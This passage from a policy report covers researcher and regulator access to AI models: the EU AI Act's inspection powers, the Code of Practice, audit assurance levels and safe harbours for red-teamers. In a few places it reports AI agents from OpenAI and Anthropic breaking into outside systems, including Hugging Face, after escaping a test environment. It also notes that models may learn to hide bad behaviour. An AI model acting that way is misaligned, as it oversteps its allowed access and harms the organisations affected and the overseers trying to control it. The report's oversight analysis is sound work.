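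The Commission has enforced a separate duty to let researchers use public data. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. X's revised plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, promises free access and faster decisions. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, notes that a tracker of earlier applications to X lists no researcher who got direct access. Researchers will have to apply again to find out whether the plan works.

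On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot on its list. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that OpenAI has four months to comply, so academics could request internal data from about the start of 2027. The duty applies to ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). It is unclear how regulators will treat a conversation in which ChatGPT searches the web only once, or never. Such conversations can reveal far more about a person's health or relationships than a list of search terms, so secure environments will matter more for this data than for counts of shared links.

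### Who needs to see what in a clinic

Article 40 limits researchers to the data they need. The same test can be applied to a clinic by asking what each party must see to judge whether a tool like Penda's helped patients.

| | Question | What it needs to see | Example from the 2025 study | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Is each patient safe, and should we keep the tool? | Named records, the tool's warnings, follow-up calls | 12 safety reports, including two deaths | Other clinics' records |
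| Evaluator | Did the tool improve patients' health? | One coded row per patient with the clinician's group, the treatment and later health | Results of follow-up calls, which about 38% answered | Names, phone numbers, exact dates of birth |
| Developer | When was the advice wrong, and why? | De-identified extracts around disputed or missed warnings | 1,069 responses that clinicians marked as bad | Most other notes |
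| Funder | Did the money buy a reliable answer? | Totals for each group, the amount of missing data, methods and spending | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% | Any individual's record |

The evaluator's hardest problem is the patients who didn't answer the phone. Let $r$ be the share who answered and $p$ the share of those who were not feeling better. The true rate $P$ among all patients lies between the rate if everyone else had recovered and the rate if nobody else had:

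$$rp \le P \le rp + (1-r)$$

For patients in the group with the tool, $r$ was about 0.385 and $p$ was 0.038, so $P$ could be anywhere from 1.5% to 63%. The upper figure is implausible, but with a range this wide, the calls can establish little about a difference of half a percentage point. An evaluator could narrow the range with records of return visits, hospital admissions and deaths.

Patients' own reports can also mislead. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients whose clinicians had prescribed inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Perhaps patients were happier when they got the medicine they expected. An evaluator who saw only where patients went next might conclude that the inappropriate prescriptions were better, so evaluators need records that link each patient's treatment to the outcome.

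Someone with access to names has to link these rows. Penda did this when it reviewed the death of a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. The silent log contained several red warnings to examine the heart and lungs more closely. The clinic can link the records itself and replace the names with codes before the evaluator sees them. But a clinic that has invested in a tool may want it to look good, so the evaluator should also check a random sample against the original records on the clinic's premises.

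The developer needs more than the 1,069 responses that clinicians disliked, because clinicians may not notice when the tool misses something. The physicians found diagnostic errors in about 20% of the rated visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green. A sample of notes from those visits would help OpenAI improve the model. Penda could remove identifiers by hand before sending the sample, since nobody would be waiting for an answer.

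Even the funder's totals could identify a patient. "One infant died at this clinic in February" contains no name, but neighbours may know which family it means. Penda could combine figures from several clinics or months until the numbers are large enough to make this unlikely, and the funder would still learn whether the tool had helped.

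## Laws and accords that require or promise outside access

Article 40 lets a regulator order an online platform to give academics its data. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power over general-purpose AI models, such as Claude or GPT-5, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission can order a developer to open a model to inspection and can choose the experts who inspect it. By early December 2026 it had sent developers many questions but, as far as is publicly known, had not ordered access to a model.

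### When the Commission may inspect a model, and how deeply

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an online edition of that part of the Act, the office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the law, only if the developer's answers to formal questions are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm in the EU, particularly after the Act's scientific panel raises an alert. It must first consult a board of the member states in either case. It can hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards before it demands access. The demand must state the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

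The Act mentions access through an API and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further and lets the Commission request access to the model's weights and the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. Access may include every level that the developer gives its own employees. Each request must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't routinely demand all of this. But it can set a minimum connection speed, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the work, as a low daily usage limit probably would.

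The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the inspectors do, though it would still need some way to check that the developer had complied. Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation can only ask a developer to promise not to keep their questions.

The Commission can hire outside experts to do the evaluation. It normally invites applications and can keep a standing list of approved experts, but it may appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Most evaluators with experience of unreleased models have such contracts. The regulation does not make them an automatic bar, so METR or Apollo could still qualify. The developer may object to an expert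 but has no veto.

Experts working for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential, and the articles on their appointment give them no right to publish. They might therefore see more than METR's team at Anthropic but tell the public less. Unlike METR, the Commission can act on an unpublished finding.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The limit is therefore 3% for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That might still be cheaper than losing a valuable secret. The Commission's stronger threat is that, in urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

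### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and the regulation on access entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong if Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

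More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The public has no comparison of evaluators' terms across companies, but the answers could give the Commission one. The Commission does not appear to have published any of the answers.

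The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents led to further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to both companies on 6 November to ask how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A request for information can't solve that problem. An honest answer based on Anthropic's first scan of its records would have been wrong, because the scan missed the fourth break-in.

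OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the European Commission's requests by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

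The EU's cybersecurity agency, which is separate from the Commission, has also obtained access to a model by negotiation. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported in September that the agency was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released that model only to approved users. The Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

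The EU's AI Office may not have enough staff to use its powers to demand access well. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts its staff at around 125, covering all its duties. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks this is nowhere near enough. Hiring outside experts would help, but the office still needs staff who can decide what access to demand and recognise an incomplete answer.

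### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

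On that reading, the Commission could investigate the Hugging Face attack but could not have demanded access to the agents before the test went wrong. Apollo and METR want to examine models during training to find such problems earlier, but they would still need a company's permission.

The companies may also dispute the Commission's reading in court. KultureGeek points out that developers of the riskiest models have duties that extend to risks arising from development, which helps the Commission's case. But four members of the European Parliament complain that the current rules leave out research, testing and development. One of them, Benifei, helped negotiate the Act, so his reading somewhat weakens the Commission's position.

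### The Code of Practice

The Commission's inspections are meant for particular cases, while the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the ordinary testing that developers arrange themselves. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign, because other companies must prove compliance another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

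Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their most capable models and give them "appropriate" access, information and time, including the 20 business days and the limits on storing test data described earlier. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and match these standards to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3.

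The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives some help in choosing between them. One of its recitals states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If Charnock and colleagues have matched the levels correctly, an evaluator of a leading model should normally get AL2, which means grey-box access, such as log-probabilities, and substantial information about the model. Few of the 2025 and 2026 evaluations seem to have provided this. The match is the researchers' own, though, and a company could argue that the state of the art is whatever the best-treated evaluators currently receive.

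The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The safety comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. That is reasonable for a small update, but two models with the same scores can differ in whether their training taught them to hide bad behaviour.

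The exception for a lack of evaluators depends on who counts as qualified. In July the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Strict scoring would make it harder for a company to use an evaluator such as Accenture, which earns money from Anthropic in several ways. But it would also shorten the list of qualified evaluators, so a company could more easily find them all busy and claim the exception. The AI Office could reduce this risk by asking which evaluators the company had approached, when, and on what terms, since an evaluator that turned down three days of black-box access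 was not really unavailable.

### State audits and the White House Accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, whereas the EU Code ties outside evaluation to individual models. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 in about seven months, so an annual audit could miss the whole period in which a model was the company's best.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic audits for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture and how it makes decisions. New releases and serious incidents would trigger additional reviews, and software would monitor the rest continuously. An annual audit can therefore work well for the things that change slowly, but it can't replace testing before a release.

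Two California bills, as they stood in 2025, dealt more with who does the checking. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Registration can expose bad auditors, but it doesn't give auditors access to companies. SB 813 would have given companies a reason to grant that access, though certifying bodies might compete for clients by requiring less of them.

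Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignores it could face embarrassment but would not be fined.

OpenAI presents its agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the Accord, although it agreed the scope of each project and decides what else the assessors may see. If such agreements are enough, companies can decide nearly everything that determines how informative an outside assessment is. Anthropic gave METR much broader access, but the Accord would apparently treat the two arrangements alike.

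Voluntary access can also end for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test Claude Opus 5.5 and two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked the companies not to share the models until American authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving access to any organisation outside the US. However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

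A legal right to access might not have solved this. US export control orders delayed the EU's tests of Mythos by months, according to The New Indian Express, and an EU official admitted that it could happen again. If the US forbade a company to share a model abroad and the EU required the company to share it, the company would have to break one set of rules or keep the model out of Europe.

### How much confidence an audit can justify

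"An external auditor" could mean one person with an API key or a team that stays for years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit can establish. Each level includes the access given at the previous levels.

| Level | Length | Access to models and technical records | Access to the organisation | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
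| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, logits, filters on or off | Organisation chart, written statements about training, interviews with key staff | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, part of the training data, records of computing use | Full safety arguments, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
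| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system or decision, internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself | Several independently chosen teams, inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

The AALs do not exactly match the access levels of Charnock and colleagues. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores from which log-probabilities are calculated, but Charnock and colleagues reserve log-probabilities for AL2.

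An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. It might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would miss dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out and anything the company had concealed. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This can reveal that the company was careless or reported only its best results. An auditor is unlikely to catch deliberate fraud below AAL-3, and AAL-4 is meant to rule out any deception that matters.

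Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from deeper audits, though according to the paper, not every author endorses every claim.

By these definitions, most of the testing of GPT-5 in 2025 was at about AAL-1. METR's team at Anthropic has the staff contact and internal access required for AAL-2, and perhaps more. But if customer data and privileged documents are closed to it, it lacks the authority to examine anything it likes, which AAL-3 requires. The Commission could demand most of the technical access for AAL-3, but the forms of access in its regulation do not include interviewing staff or reading their messages. It might therefore learn a great deal about a model and less about how the company's managers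 had handled a warning.

An assurance level also depends on the auditor's competence. Without checks on auditors, a company could hire whichever one applied a label such as "AAL-2" most loosely. Brundage and colleagues want a body that oversees AI auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. They would also require cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies.

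### Researchers with no agreement

All these arrangements are for evaluators whom a company or government has chosen. Many other researchers buy ordinary accounts and look for faults. If they try to make a model produce something dangerous, they may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue them.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting their findings. In a technical safe harbour, it also protects them from losing their accounts, for example by letting independent reviewers decide who is a genuine researcher. The second protection matters because a company can close an account without going to court, which can end a study suddenly. Researchers who depend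 on their accounts also have a reason not to report embarrassing results.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A request for working malware looks much the same from either, so the company can't rely on the prompt to tell them apart. Independent vetting helps, but it takes time and favours people at well-known institutions. Vetting people afterwards, through an appeal, is open to more of them but leaves them without an account while they wait.

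Another objection is that safe harbours could leave people harmed by testing without compensation. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours only if they avoid a "liability gap" and protect only those who follow established good practice. In the incidents at Anthropic, if a law had excused everyone involved in good-faith testing, the organisations that Claude broke into might have had nobody to claim against. A company's own promise carries less of this risk, because the company can give up only its own right to sue. For the same reason, the promise protects researchers less, since it doesn't bind prosecutors or third parties whose systems researchers damage.

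Company policies give independent researchers some freedom. OpenAI, for example, lets evaluators publish independent tests of released models without its approval. But permission to publish results is different from permission to run the test, and monitoring can hinder a test before it produces any results. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5, a researcher probing the safeguards would be among the people most likely to attract attention.

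The EU's rules give outside researchers little help. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Approved academics can get data from ChatGPT's search function under Article 40. None of these measures gives outside researchers a right to test a model or prevents a company from closing their accounts.
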